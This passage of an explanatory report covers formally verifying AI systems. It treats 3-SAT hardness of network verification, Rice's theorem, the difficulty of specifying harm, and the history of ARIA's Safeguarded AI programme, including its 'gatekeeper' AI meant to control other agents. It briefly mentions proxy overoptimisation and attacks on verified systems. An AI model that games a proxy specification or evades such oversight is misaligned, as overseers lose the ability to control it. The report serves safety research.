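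One member of that family is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three variables. It becomes a question about a network if each variable is an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable excludes values such as 0.5, because this term is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can reach zero exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any such network's output is always positive could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, half of them from formulas with no solution.

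NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier can still finish quickly on a particular network, as α,β-CROWN did on most of Kaulen's problems. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no future verifier will be fast on every network.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

**Rice's theorem** (1953) shows that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of what programs do, unless all programs have that property or none do.

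No procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the word. The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so a procedure that could always detect the word could also determine whether any program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

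This does not make it impossible to prove AI systems safe. The theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program, and the shuttle's proof covers just one. A verifier can also return "don't know", and a developer can refuse to deploy any system that gets this result. Engineers can also design a system from the start so that a proof is feasible, by keeping the network small or replacing parts of it with ordinary code.

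Rice's theorem does not apply to a network that performs a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs, because in principle someone could try every input. This is impractical for a chatbot, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that writes and runs its own programs without a time limit is closer to the case the theorem covers, but its operator can impose a time limit or allow only programs that come with a proof.

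### Whether anyone can specify harm

The main objection to guaranteed safety is that harm to people cannot be modelled well enough for a proof to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues take this objection seriously and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm would be as open to overoptimisation as a proxy reward.

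They reply first that many valuable specifications avoid the problem. Engineers could try to prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. These specifications need far less information than a complete account of what people want, and a developer could check them without deciding what counts as harm. This is their strongest reply, but it does not cover general-purpose chatbots.

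For systems that deal with people, they suggest conservative models, in which a person may do anything within a wide range. But a range wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful system. If the driver ahead of the shuttle might reverse, even a stationary shuttle can end up less than 2 metres from the car ahead, and the verifier would have to reject every controller. A designer would then have to assume something about drivers that is usually but not always true.

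Language models might also help to build these models by writing them as readable programs. They might criticise proposed specifications too, and find cases where two candidates disagree, but people would still have to judge the results. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

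Two of their replies are more general. The first is that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier must cover everything the system might do. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but tests on real roads can also reveal what the designers forgot. A few weeks of driving would probably show the shuttle's engineers that they had left out cyclists.

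### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas covered in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It grew out of a document by Dalrymple (2023), which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped that demonstrations in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

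That plan changed in November 2025. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning side, but cancelled the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

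ARIA then made cybersecurity the main area for demonstrations and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects continued. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her May 2026 plan gives another reason for the change: an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

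The programme now concentrates on proving properties of the software that AI agents write, rather than of the agents themselves. This avoids much of the dispute about harm, because a specification for a firewall can refer to data packets and permissions. The approach has a precedent in an earlier American military programme, where formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. But the specification can still be wrong, since a firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies any rule that only forbids letting harmful packets through. The world model can also be incomplete, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical flaws in the hardware.

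Results so far are preliminary, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the toolkit as still being built and tested. The page highlights a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising applications, and is now building and testing products with industrial partners. ARIA has also funded 15 smaller projects of up to £500,000 each, including one by Daniel Murfet on singular learning theory and one by Joar Skalse on using language models to produce large logic-based expert systems.

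In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme into a broader research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says the earlier remit continues in full and the move did not affect active funding. It is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system, according to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
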